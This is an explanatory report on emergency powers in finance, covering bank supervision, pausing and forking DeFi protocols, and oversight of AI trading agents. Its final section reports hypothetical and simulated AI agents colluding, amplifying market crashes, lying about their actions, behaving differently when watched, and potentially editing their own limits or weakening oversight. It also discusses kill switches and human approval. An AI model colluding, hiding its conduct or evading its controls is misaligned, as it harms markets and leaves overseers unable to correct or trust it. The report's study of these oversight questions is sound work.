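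Conditions on emergency powers need not prevent a strong response. Congress tightened the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power in 2010, and the Federal Reserve still used it extensively in 2020 and again in 2023. Kelly's objection concerns quiet tolerance between firms, which escapes review but is hard to replace with formal powers. A troubled bank won't openly ask officials to postpone its margin calls, because the request would reveal that it is in trouble.

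### Less discretion for bank examiners

American regulators have recently reduced supervisors' discretion in ordinary times. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed new limits on when examiners can formally criticise a bank, and they adopted the final rule on 27 August 2026. The rule directs examiners to focus on material financial risks and limits how far back they can look, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). The agencies said they wanted less attention to process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

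FDIC Chairman Travis Hill said in October that the rule would focus oversight without weakening it. Later that month, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop their new limits on bank examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her concern that the limits could keep supervisors from staying ahead of AI risks.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure supports both sides. Its examiners, who worked for the Federal Reserve and so would not have been subject to this rule, focused on risk-management processes and paid too little attention to rising interest rates. But the Federal Reserve (2023) also found that when supervisors identified weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them. Requiring stronger grounds for criticism could make that second problem more common, because a weakness may not look like a material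 financial risk until depositors have begun to leave.

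## Can anyone stop a smart contract or a blockchain?

Someone can stop most smart contracts and many blockchains, including ones promoted as unstoppable. Fletcher, Martinez and Schwarcz write in *Regulating DeFi Platforms* (2026) that few decentralised finance (DeFi) platforms are truly decentralised. The founder of one, Wonderland, shut it down after 55 percent of the users who voted had opposed the closure. For *Building Castles in the Sky?*, Charamba, Shum and Arner interviewed ten DeFi specialists in 2023, and all ten saw significant centralised elements in the system.

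Charamba and colleagues give only a few examples of systems generally accepted as decentralised, including Bitcoin, the trading program Uniswap, and Tornado Cash, which mixes users' funds to hide where they came from. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022, its core contracts kept running because nobody had a key that could change them. But Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, could block about $75,000 of USDC linked to Tornado Cash, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026).

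### Six ways to intervene

Programmers can include a pause function in a smart contract, which blocks the contract's transactions until someone lifts the pause. Only the holder of a particular cryptographic key can use it. Many projects divide this power with a multi-signature wallet, which requires a minimum number of key holders to agree, such as four out of six. Other methods work on a token or on the blockchain itself. Validators, the operators who approve transactions on many blockchains, can refuse to process some of them. In a fork, operators adopt new software with different rules, and anyone who refuses can keep using the old version.

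Elem and Talmon describe examples of each method.

| Method | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause function | Key holders | Liqwid, a lending program, gave its core team a one-signature kill switch meant to work within 5 to 15 minutes |
| Emergency council | A committee with limited powers | Radiant Capital's council paused its program on three blockchains within two hours of the start of a $50 million theft |
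| Token-holder vote | Holders of governance tokens | MakerDAO voters changed the terms for swapping USDC when it fell below a dollar in March 2023 |
| Issuer freeze | The company that issues the token | Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company in January 2026 |
| Validator refusal | Enough of the blockchain's operators | BNB Chain's validators halted the whole blockchain during a $570 million theft in October 2022 |
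| Fork | Everyone who chooses which software to run | Ethereum moved stolen funds in July 2016 |

Elem and Talmon also cite a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with fairly small changes. VeChain, one of these blockchains, objected to the description. Its validators do block certain addresses, but it says its community authorised this by vote in 2019.

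### The DAO fork

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. On 17 June 2016 an attacker began to drain it. The contract let investors split off their share into a new "child" fund, and the attacker repeated the request before the first one finished, collecting the same share many times. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund, then worth $50 million to $60 million, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*.

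Nobody could pause The DAO, but its own rules kept the attacker from withdrawing ether from the child fund for at least 27 days. Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, announced this on the first day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), along with a proposed "soft fork". Under the fork, Ethereum's operators, then called miners, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds. A week later Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, asked the community whether to go ahead. Developers abandoned the plan after researchers found that attackers could use it to make miners process computationally heavy transactions without being paid. Meanwhile, according to Fortune (2016), a group of friendly hackers tried to steal the money back and partly succeeded.

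The remaining option was a "hard fork", which would move the ether without the attacker's signature. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make this decision. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, 87 percent of the votes favoured the fork, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*, although the holders of most ether didn't vote. The poll wasn't binding. Developers wrote the new software, and each miner decided whether to run it.

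The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the attack. It moved about 12 million ether, including the ether that the friendly hackers had secured, into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that about 85 percent of miners were on the new version.

The fork transferred funds from a list of accounts into the recovery contract, according to the Ethereum Foundation's technical specification, *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*. It left everyone else's transactions from the preceding month in place, although Fortune called it a "full rollback".

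Some users rejected even this limited change and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the stolen ether. In a declaration published by Ethereum Classic, they supported a blockchain "free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". The Ethereum Foundation put its resources behind the new version, citing the poll and the number of developers who had adopted it (Buterin, 2016, *Onward from the Hard Fork*).

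The rescue succeeded largely because the attacker had to wait, but it also helped that many people had money at stake, since The DAO held roughly 15 percent of all ether. In 2017 a coding accident locked about 514,000 ether in wallets made by Parity, a software company. A proposal to release it with another fork lost a vote in 2018, and the ether stayed locked. The two cases fit Katharina Pistor's argument that a loss gets relief when it affects enough of the system.

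### Sui and Cetus

Cetus is the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. On 22 May 2025, an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in its code to get credit for a huge deposit after putting in almost nothing, then withdrew about $223 million of other people's tokens. ITC.ua published a timeline of the response.

| Time after the theft began | Response |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | Monitoring systems detected unusual activity |
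| 22 minutes | Cetus identified the source |
| 27 minutes | Cetus shut its main trading pools |
| 49 minutes | Cetus disabled all the affected contracts |
| 2 hours 19 minutes | Validators began refusing the attacker's transactions |

By then the attacker had moved roughly $60 million to other blockchains, where Sui's validators had no power. About $162 million remained in two Sui accounts.

Each Sui validator's software can read a list of addresses whose transactions it should reject. Validators vote in proportion to their stake, the tokens they and their supporters have pledged. A transaction needs the approval of more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with just over a third can block it by refusing.

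They did this without a formal vote. A Sui Foundation representative said that neither the foundation nor Mysten Labs, Sui's main developer, could control validators or block addresses, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test*. In a commentary published alongside Haotian's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, 0x_Todd argued that the foundation or its developers in effect write the list and most validators adopt it automatically. Both accounts can be true, because validators were free to refuse, but more than a hundred independent operators would have struggled to agree on a list within hours if nobody had proposed one.

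Blocking the accounts kept the money from the attacker but did not return it to Cetus's users. Mysten Labs proposed software that could move the money without the attacker's signature, then withdrew the proposal within hours, after a backlash. A few days later, at Cetus's request, the foundation organised a vote on a version that allowed only two specified transactions.

The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) sets out the rules for the vote. Voting opened on 27 May for up to seven days. The proposal would pass if validators with more than half of the stake voted yes or no, and if more stake backed yes than no. The foundation excluded its own stake. Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended early. The money was to go to a wallet controlled by Cetus, the foundation and OtterSec, a security auditor. Each of the three held two keys, and any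 transfer needed four of the six. Cetus reopened on 8 June with help from a $30 million loan from the foundation, according to The Defiant's *Cetus Protocol Relaunches, Restores Over 50% TVL After $220 Million Exploit*.

Because the two decisions were separate, validators could freeze the money quickly and decide later what to do with it. They froze it without a vote authorizing them to do so, although the later vote clearly authorized them to return it.

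### Halts in November 2025

Elem and Talmon describe how Balancer, another exchange, let its power to pause older trading pools expire, so that nobody could interfere with them. A thief later drained those pools, while Balancer's team paused newer ones with the same weakness.

Validators on Berachain halted the blockchain. Sonic Labs froze the suspected attacker's accounts on the Sonic blockchain within two hours, but 78.5 percent of the funds escaped because the attacker had signed permissions that let another address collect the tokens. StakeWise, which issues tokens representing ether that its users have pledged to Ethereum, had more success. Its seven-member emergency council destroyed stolen tokens in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements, recovering $20.7 million. StakeWise then began a vote on giving up that power.

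### What do 705 incidents show?

Elem and Talmon collected 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026 and classified the possible interventions by scope and authority. Scope is how much an intervention affects, whether an account, one feature of a program, a whole program, a token or an entire blockchain. Authority is who can trigger it, whether key holders, a council, or the community through a vote or other collective decision.

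They judged that an emergency mechanism could have applied in 601 of the incidents, in which $9.6 billion was lost. They excluded another $61.8 billion lost in ten collapses, such as the failure of the Terra stablecoin, because they thought no pause could have helped. Fewer than 50 incidents accounted for about 80 percent of the $9.6 billion. An emergency power that goes unused for years may therefore still be worth having in case of one very large theft.

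Someone intervened in 130 of the 601 cases. For the results below, Elem and Talmon selected 52 cases with verified timing and outcomes.

| Authority | Cases | Typical time to act | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote or community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

All five cases in the last row are in the sample because a vote or community decision was decisive, so the row doesn't show that voting is the best way to stop a theft. Several of the cases were recoveries of money that someone else had already frozen. Sui's score of 73 percent, for example, is about the share of stolen funds that its validators had frozen before the vote.

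Narrow interventions did no worse than broad ones. Those aimed at an account or feature had a median success of 25.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for those aimed at a program or blockchain, and they were slightly faster, at 90 minutes rather than 114. Elem and Talmon did not measure the harm to uninvolved users, but freezing one account should generally disrupt fewer people than halting a blockchain. Both success figures are low, which suggests that most of the money was usually gone before anyone acted.

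The sample limits these findings, because cases with good public records may differ from the other 78 interventions. Responders may also have chosen broad measures for the worst attacks. The response times start at the first credible alert, so they exclude the time before anyone noticed the theft, which was six days for the $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge in 2022.

Elem and Talmon offer a formula for choosing who should hold the power:

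Expected cost = standing cost + chance of attack × (minutes to stop it × loss per minute + cost of disruption)

Suppose a program has a 10 percent chance of an attack that would take $1 million a minute, and pausing it would cost users $2 million. If key holders can pause it in 30 minutes, the expected loss is 10 percent of $32 million, or $3.2 million. If a council takes 75 minutes, the expected loss is $7.7 million. The council is better only if the loss of user trust from giving key holders this power makes their standing cost at least $4.5 million higher than the council's. Elem and Talmon accept that nobody can measure the standing cost with much confidence, so the formula is more useful for comparing assumptions than for settling the choice.

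### Automatic circuit breakers

Even 30 minutes is too slow for some attacks. Only an automatic control can stop a flash loan attack, in which the attacker borrows a large sum, uses it to exploit a program and repays it, all within a single transaction.

In January 2026, Linea, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, introduced a system that simulates each transaction and drops any that would break a rule set by a program's developers. The rules list results that should never happen, such as a healthy loan becoming eligible for forced sale within one transaction. The system is fast enough to stop a transaction before it goes through, but it only protects against results that someone thought to forbid, which is the same limitation Hilary Allen objected to in self-executing contracts.

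In *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi*, Vander Vos proposes building a circuit breaker into the token itself. If the price fell too far, the token's contract would reject all transfers for five minutes. Traders couldn't avoid the pause by switching exchanges, because the contract would reject transfers there too. Checking the price at every transfer would be thorough but expensive, while checking at intervals could miss a sudden fall. An outside price service could also trigger the pause, but anyone who corrupted that service could freeze the token at will.

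A pause like this would also stop borrowers from adding the token as collateral and lenders from selling it. If a $100 loan has $120 of collateral when the pause begins, and the collateral's market value drops to $95 before the pause ends, the lender is $5 short. Vander Vos presents the design without testing it.

*ASAS-BridgeAMM* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests a circuit breaker for a bridge that moves value between blockchains. The bridge normally deducts 0.3 percent from a transfer. If messages arrive late, it raises the deduction to as much as 5 percent and tightens its limits. It stops withdrawals if conditions become bad enough, for example if a price moves by 50 percent. In a replay of 547 days of market prices, it restricted transfers 141 times and halted them four times. Across 100,000 simulated runs, losses never exceeded 0.19 percent of the collateral.

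You and colleagues say that their design cuts the worst-case loss by 73 percent, but their figures don't support that number. They give the ordinary bridge's loss as both "unbounded" and more than 5 percent, and a fall from 5 percent to 0.19 percent would be a 96 percent reduction. The simulations also varied price falls and delays, which are the signals the breaker monitors. A thief with stolen keys, like the one who robbed Ronin, could send valid-looking messages on time without moving any price.

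### The crash of October 2025

Some supporters of DeFi consider its lack of an off switch a strength, because nobody can close the market when its users most need to trade. They can point to 10 October 2025, when President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and bitcoin fell by about 14 percent. According to the data firm CoinGlass, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, a record. About $10 billion of this was on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain. Hyperliquid and Aave, the largest DeFi lender, stayed open, while some customers of Binance, a company-run exchange, complained that they couldn't place orders.

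Staying open helped people who wanted to trade or repay a loan, but it did little for those with large debts. A trader who had borrowed 90 percent of the price of some bitcoin lost everything once the price fell 10 percent, and did not benefit when it partly recovered over the next few days. Hyperliquid also closed some profitable positions automatically because the traders on the losing side could not cover their losses. It interrupted valid bargains, as the London Metal Exchange did with nickel, but it followed a formula instead of an executive's decision.

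An off switch would not necessarily have prevented these losses. Binance could have paused trading across its exchange, but it kept the market open. A token called USDe, meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while trading near a dollar on the main DeFi exchanges. Binance later paid about $283 million to customers who lost money because of such price errors. Aave avoided many forced sales of USDe because its risk managers had already tied the price it used for USDe to that of another stablecoin.

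Fletcher and colleagues want monitors to be able to pause or slow forced sales when a price looks wrong or when many simultaneous sales could trigger more. USDe at 65 cents fits the first case well. Bitcoin's fall is a harder case, because it began with real news, and lenders would have taken the losses if the price had kept falling during a pause.

### A power to stop can become a power to steal

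Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026 to attackers who had obtained the powers of its security council. They posed as a trading firm, met people from Drift at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. According to Travers Smith, they eventually obtained the equivalent of a signed blank cheque from the council. The attackers listed a worthless token as collateral, removed the limits on withdrawals and emptied Drift's vaults in twelve minutes.

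This is a strong argument against broad emergency powers, but a weaker one against a simple pause. A thief with a key that could only stop withdrawals could disrupt the exchange or demand a ransom, but could not take customers' money. Drift's changes also took effect without a waiting period. A project could let a few people pause it immediately, but require more approvals and a delay before anyone changes the rules or moves funds.

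Those limits would not prevent censorship. After the hacker, Haotian asks, "who gets frozen tomorrow?" World Liberty Financial, a crypto company linked to the Trump family, blocked about $107 million of its own token held by Justin Sun, a large investor. Sun said he had done nothing wrong. Even a well-meaning council could freeze an innocent person's account if it traced stolen money to the wrong address.

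People who can move funds may also have to answer to courts. On 18 April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, and some of the proceeds reached Arbitrum, a blockchain built on Ethereum. Nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's security council could together change Arbitrum's core contract. The council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council added a function to that contract, used it to move 30,766 ether without the thieves' key, and restored the original code, all in one step. The ether was worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

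ForkLog reports that in early May a New York court barred Arbitrum from releasing the ether. People with an unpaid 2015 judgment against North Korea had asked for the order, arguing that the ether now belonged to North Korea. Kelp's users were the obvious people to repay, but once the council had shown it could seize the ether, others could ask a court for it too.

### What does the law require?

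The GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, requires issuers of payment stablecoins in the United States to have the technology to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze, destroy or block the transfer of their coins. Such an order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Issuers must also be able to block transactions that break federal or state law. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

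These duties fall on the issuer, not on the blockchain or every program that uses the coin. For example, an issuer could freeze the dollar coins in a lending program while the program kept selling borrowers' ether. The act also doesn't require issuers to freeze coins to calm a market. It is aimed mainly at crime and sanctions evasion, and barely addresses the fire sales that worry Allen.

Since September 2025, Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act has required smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a way to stop or interrupt their operation. One example would be a factory's agreement to supply machine records to an insurer. The article does not cover an ordinary DeFi loan. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting it.

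The EU's main crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, exempts services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary. Charamba and colleagues note that other countries' rules and international guidance also tend to leave them out. This encourages developers to give up the keys to their programs, because a developer who keeps a pause function in case of theft is more likely to count as an intermediary with legal duties.

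## Can people still intervene when AI agents trade and pay?

Someone with the right key can stop most smart contracts. A firm can usually stop its own AI agent more simply, by cutting off the agent's access to the firm's accounts. Most agents in finance still have little authority, so people have plenty of chances to step in. Regulators worry more about agents gaining authority, because agents can act faster than anyone can check, and many may react to the same news in the same way.

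### What agents do in late 2026

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms about their use of agents and published the results in October 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main figures.

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people still make | 80% |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
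| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The percentages add up to 150, so many firms must use more than one kind of agent. They also measure the number of firms rather than the amount of money. A bank whose agent files expense claims could appear in the same row as a fund whose agent buys stocks.

Other surveys should be read with similar care. Seers (2026) reported that 52 percent of finance firms were already using agentic AI, citing the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, but the law firm Burges Salmon describes that group as experimenting. According to its *An eye on AI in financial services*, only about 21 percent of firms had moved past the pilot stage, and most of those were probably technology companies with narrow, repeatable tasks.

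Professional trading firms have been cautious with autonomous AI. *Agents of change* (2026), a speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reported that in June firms mostly used it for lower-risk work such as research. Some firms let a learning program look for patterns in prices and then have a conventional program trade on them. The AI can still be wrong about what to buy, but the orders follow steps that a programmer wrote.

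Ordinary customers have mainly used agents for recommendations and then made the purchase themselves. Technology companies and payment systems are now trying to automate the purchase too, so that a customer could ask an agent to book a holiday or refill the fridge. The FCA's chief data officer expected such products to reach the British market early in 2026, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). By November companies had launched consumer agents in other countries, and some banks had restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026).

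A trading firm is better equipped than a retail customer to notice and stop a misbehaving agent. The firm has order limits, surveillance staff and usually a kill switch, while a customer whose agent moves her savings at 3 a.m. may not find out until morning. Her account is too small to affect a market, but a million customers using the same agent might affect one.

### How AI agents differ from older trading programs

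The computers at Knight Capital and Citigroup followed their instructions exactly, so staff could explain every trade once they had found the old code or the mistyped number. An AI agent can cause trouble even if nobody has made such a mistake.

Jonathan Hall's *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) explains why with two imaginary traders. Hall, a former trader and an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), was speaking for himself. The imaginary traders are deep neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting the connections between many layers of simple calculations. "Val" estimates what an asset is worth and buys it when it is cheap, while "Flo" tries to predict what other traders will do.

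If Val earns more than human traders, investors will give it their money, and traders who saw things differently will go out of business. Firms will copy whichever design works best. Hall suspects that human limitations help keep markets diverse, because no one can read everything and traders who notice different things will sometimes take opposite sides of a trade. Perfectly informed agents with the same model would all try to sell at once. He compares this to the 1990s, when funds and banks hired mathematicians to look for similar opportunities, until the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998.

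Hall calls this an intuition and gives the case against it. Agents trained on different data, or to make money over different periods, might disagree as much as people do. New models could also make markets more diverse for a while. But Hilary Allen had already worried that robo-advisers would make the same choices for thousands of customers, and the FPC now says that financial firms increasingly depend on the same technology and outside suppliers. If two rival funds rent a model from the same company, their agents could interpret a headline in much the same way.

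Flo's designers want profit, so they reward it in training, and Flo may learn that it earns most when markets are unstable. It would then gain from making a market fall worse. Nobody would see this on an ordinary day, because there would be no fall to amplify. Hall also cites an experiment by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in which simulated AI traders learned to avoid competing with each other, although nobody had told them to collude. They made nearly as much as a cartel would have, while prices in the simulated market became less informative and trading became harder.

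Human traders face the same temptations, and the law already forbids market abuse. Flo's manager could train it on the rulebook, but an agent's goals can change afterwards. New training sometimes overwrites what a network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and agents that trade with each other can shape each other's learning. A test therefore doesn't show how an agent will behave months later, and it may not even show how the agent behaves at the time. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Breeden has compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching.

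Even an honest agent may be hard to understand in time. In a well-known 2014 experiment, researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, but an image-recognition network became highly confident that it showed a gibbon. Anyone who can recognise a panda can see that the network was wrong. Hall asks what would happen if a tiny change in prices flipped a trading agent from "buy" to "strong sell". Its supervisor would have no picture to check, and could find it hard to tell whether the agent had found a real warning in the data or made a similar mistake.

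Engineers can build a simpler model that approximates the agent's reasoning, but the same simple model can fit several different agents, whose differences may matter most in a crisis. An agent built on a language model can also describe its reasons in words. This is more useful to an investigator who has a week than to a supervisor who has a minute to read the explanation and decide whether to believe it.

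### Crashes in simulated markets

Researchers have started to build artificial markets to study how AI agents behave in a crash, because regulators can't wait for a real one. In September 2026 Wang and Saxena published a simulation with 400 agents, in which a crash the size of the one in May 2010 deepened from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent. Under current US rules, the smaller fall would trigger one market-wide halt, while the larger would trigger two and leave the market less than three percentage points from closing for the day.

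Wang and Saxena also ran the market 300 times with a false headline, and the exchange's pause never started. A pause that depends on prices starts only when they reach a threshold, so investors who believe a false story and sell 4 percent too cheaply lose money without triggering it.

The simulation has only four hundred traders, far fewer than a real stock market, and the size of the crash depends on how the researchers built the agents and what share of the trading they assigned to them. The result is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it is a poor basis for predicting how far a real market would fall.

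An exchange could react earlier if it watched the agents as well as the price. It might pause trading when an unusual number of agents switched from buying to selling within a few seconds. Some of these pauses would be false alarms. If the exchange wrongly halted trading on 2 percent of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, it would do so about five times a year. If a real rush to sell happened once in five years, there would be about 25 needless halts for each useful one. Traders might then ignore the halts or plan around them.

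The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. In this work, called Project Logos, agents based on language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. Breeden says the Bank of England wants to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding, where traders copy each other or react alike. Knowing this could be more useful than a single estimate of how bad a crash would be. For instance, regulators would want firms to use different suppliers if herding came mainly from shared models, but changing suppliers would do little if it came from similar instructions.

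### From kill switches to market-wide halts

British officials have gradually moved from asking what each firm should do to asking whether anyone could stop a whole market of agents. Hall started with firms in May 2024, when he said that their trading agents need internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch, because nobody can make the agents fully predictable. He also held managers responsible for whatever their agents did, even if they had relied on a simplified explanation of the agent that turned out to be wrong, because they had chosen such a complicated program.

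In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that AI posed no systemic risk to markets at the time, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank became concerned, it would tend to speak to the firms involved first.

The committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Breeden rejected this in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was already testing whether AI agents would herd.

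At a meeting in February, members of a group that advises the Bank of England and the FCA raised two doubts about kill switches, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Agents might act too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers to contain the damage, and shutting down an agent could disrupt an important service that depended on it. The members were giving their own views, not Bank policy.

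Breeden went further on 30 June, in a speech at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal. She said that relying on a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves an automated action before it takes effect, was unlikely to be realistic for everything agents do. She also suggested using the Bank of England's simulations to explore whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. Some press reports fairly described this as a measure under consideration, but she didn't say who would control such guardrails or what would trigger them.

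The FCA's *Mills Review*, from July, also concluded that risks were moving from single firms to the whole system as AI went from recommending actions to taking them. But it advised against rushing to write rules, and described the FCA's existing approach, which judges firms by how their customers fare, as the right foundation.

On 30 September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote about the most advanced AI models in general. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quotes his warning that models which improve themselves could weaken society's ability to oversee them. He wanted rigorous tests, before and after a model's release, to make sure that "intervention is both possible and effective". Formal regulation might come later, but he didn't think it was the right place to start. Popowicz's headline, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of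 regulation* (2026), shortens this to "AI kill switch", but as Ingham reports it, Bailey asked for evidence that people can intervene, which is useful however they do it. On the same day the FPC said that risks to financial stability had grown since the summer, and gave AI as one of several reasons.

Hall warned in November that AI agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). He had raised all three concerns in his 2024 speech, while describing a thought experiment.

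At its meeting on 19 November, the FPC judged that important parts of the financial system still made little use of AI agents. But it said that as agents became faster and more independent, firms would have to change their own controls, including the arrangements for human involvement. It also said that someone would need to assess whether the safeguards for the whole system were good enough. It didn't propose a new power to halt agents.

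International work has also concentrated on firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI on 10 June. By late November the Board had 12 practices, covering management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling, according to Business Quarter. The Board can't make law, so national regulators will decide how much force the practices have. Good incident management would help a bank shut down one agent, but it wouldn't help an exchange decide what to do when a hundred banks' agents were selling together.

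### Approving every action, or setting limits first

A human in the loop can catch a mistake before it costs anything, but reviewing trades takes time. If an agent proposes 1,000 trades in a day and a supervisor spends 30 seconds on each, she will need eight hours and twenty minutes without a break, and prices will have moved before she answers. If she spends three seconds on each, she will finish in 50 minutes but can't check much.

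Human approval works better for rare, large decisions. A fund could let its agent make trades of up to $100,000 and require a person to approve anything larger. The fund would also need to limit the agent's total trading, because otherwise the agent could buy $5 million of shares in 50 trades without anyone's approval.

Limits set in advance can be enforced as fast as the agent acts. A person decides how much the agent may buy, how much it may lose and which markets it may enter, and a separate program enforces those limits. The separation matters because an agent that could edit its own limits would not be bound by them. Nobody has to understand the agent's reasons for the limits to work. The program rejects an order for twice the permitted amount whether the agent had a good idea or misread its input.

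But each firm's limits cover only that firm. If 200 firms each let an agent sell up to $20 million of stock-index futures, and all the agents read the same news and sell the full amount, together they sell $4 billion. That is almost as much as the mutual fund company set out to sell before the flash crash of 2010, yet no agent has broken a rule or exceeded its firm's limit. The FPC had this kind of case in mind when it said that actions each firm intended could still be destabilising together.

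Firms often describe both stop-loss rules and caps on new orders as risk limits, but stop-loss rules can make this worse. They can force an agent to sell in a crash, and Hall points out that traders with similar rules may all sell at about the same time. A cap that only blocks new orders stops the agent from selling, so it doesn't add to the selling, but the firm has to keep whatever it already owns.

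A power to halt transactions is meant to catch problems that the limits miss, but it works only if someone notices the problem and is willing to act. Accountability works even more slowly, because the penalty comes after the failure. British regulators can hold senior managers personally responsible for failures in their area, and the FCA has said that this will apply to AI agents. This gives managers a reason to test agents properly and keep their limits tight, but no manager could repay everyone else's losses from a market-wide crash.

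### How well do people supervise machines?

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how well people could keep watch for rare signals, as wartime radar operators had to. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and reported when it occasionally jumped twice as far. Although the task was easy, they missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour because almost nothing happened. People supervising a reliable trading agent could miss its rare errors for the same reason.

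There is also good evidence for the automation bias that Allen describes. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that warned them about problems and was usually right. When it failed to flag a problem, these students were more likely to miss it than students flying without the computer. They also sometimes followed its advice even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Students in a simulator have less at stake than traders, but Citigroup's trader made much the same mistake in 2022.

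Both experiments suggest that a person who approves an agent's actions one after another will eventually approve nearly everything. An approval rate of 99.9 percent might mean that the agent is excellent or that the supervisor has stopped checking, and her manager can't tell which from the rate. The manager could find out by inserting some deliberately bad proposals and counting how many the supervisor rejects.

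Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Companies often automate a decision because a computer makes it better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check the computer's decisions. If that person could judge them in the time available, the company wouldn't have needed the computer. The person also gets worse at the job through lack of practice. Hall remembers when traders raced to react to economic data themselves, and he says no sensible person now expects to make money that way. After using agents for a few years, a firm may have a kill switch but hardly anyone who can trade without the agents.

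This evidence counts most heavily against having a person approve each action, and less against a simple halt. Judging whether a trade is wise requires following the agent's reasoning, but a person can stop an agent after it loses $1 million with only a reliable figure for the loss and permission to act. Firms can also rehearse a halt. Staff who have practiced switching off an agent when markets are calm are more likely to do it promptly in a crash, and the rehearsal may reveal that the switch doesn't work.

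### Stopping the agents can remove the buyers

A halt that applies only to AI agents could help or hurt a falling market, depending on what the agents were doing. The table shows two cases. In both, people and ordinary programs are offering to sell $50 million of shares at the current price and to buy $20 million.

| Orders at the current price | Agents mostly buying | Agents mostly selling |
|---|---|---|
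| Other traders' sell orders | $50 million | $50 million |
| Other traders' buy orders | $20 million | $20 million |
| Agents' sell orders | $40 million | $60 million |
| Agents' buy orders | $60 million | $40 million |
| Shortage of buyers with agents running | $10 million | $50 million |
| Shortage of buyers with agents stopped | $30 million | $30 million |

In the first version, stopping the agents triples the shortage, even though they did almost half of the selling. In the second, it cuts the shortage by two-fifths. An official watching the price fall couldn't tell the two versions apart without knowing which orders came from agents. Something like the first version may have happened in May 2010, when many firms paused their own trading programs.

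Halting the whole market avoids this problem because it stops the other sellers too. But everyone who needs to trade has to wait, and sellers may rush to sell if they see the halt coming.

Switching off an agent halfway through a task can also be dangerous. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of shares and is about to sell $10 million of futures to protect the firm against a fall. If someone stops it between the two steps, a 5 percent drop costs the firm about $500,000 that the futures would have covered. A well-designed kill switch would let the agent finish reducing its risk, or hand the job to a simpler program. Designers have to decide beforehand which actions count as reducing risk, and an agent that had misjudged its own position could increase the firm's risk while trying to reduce it.

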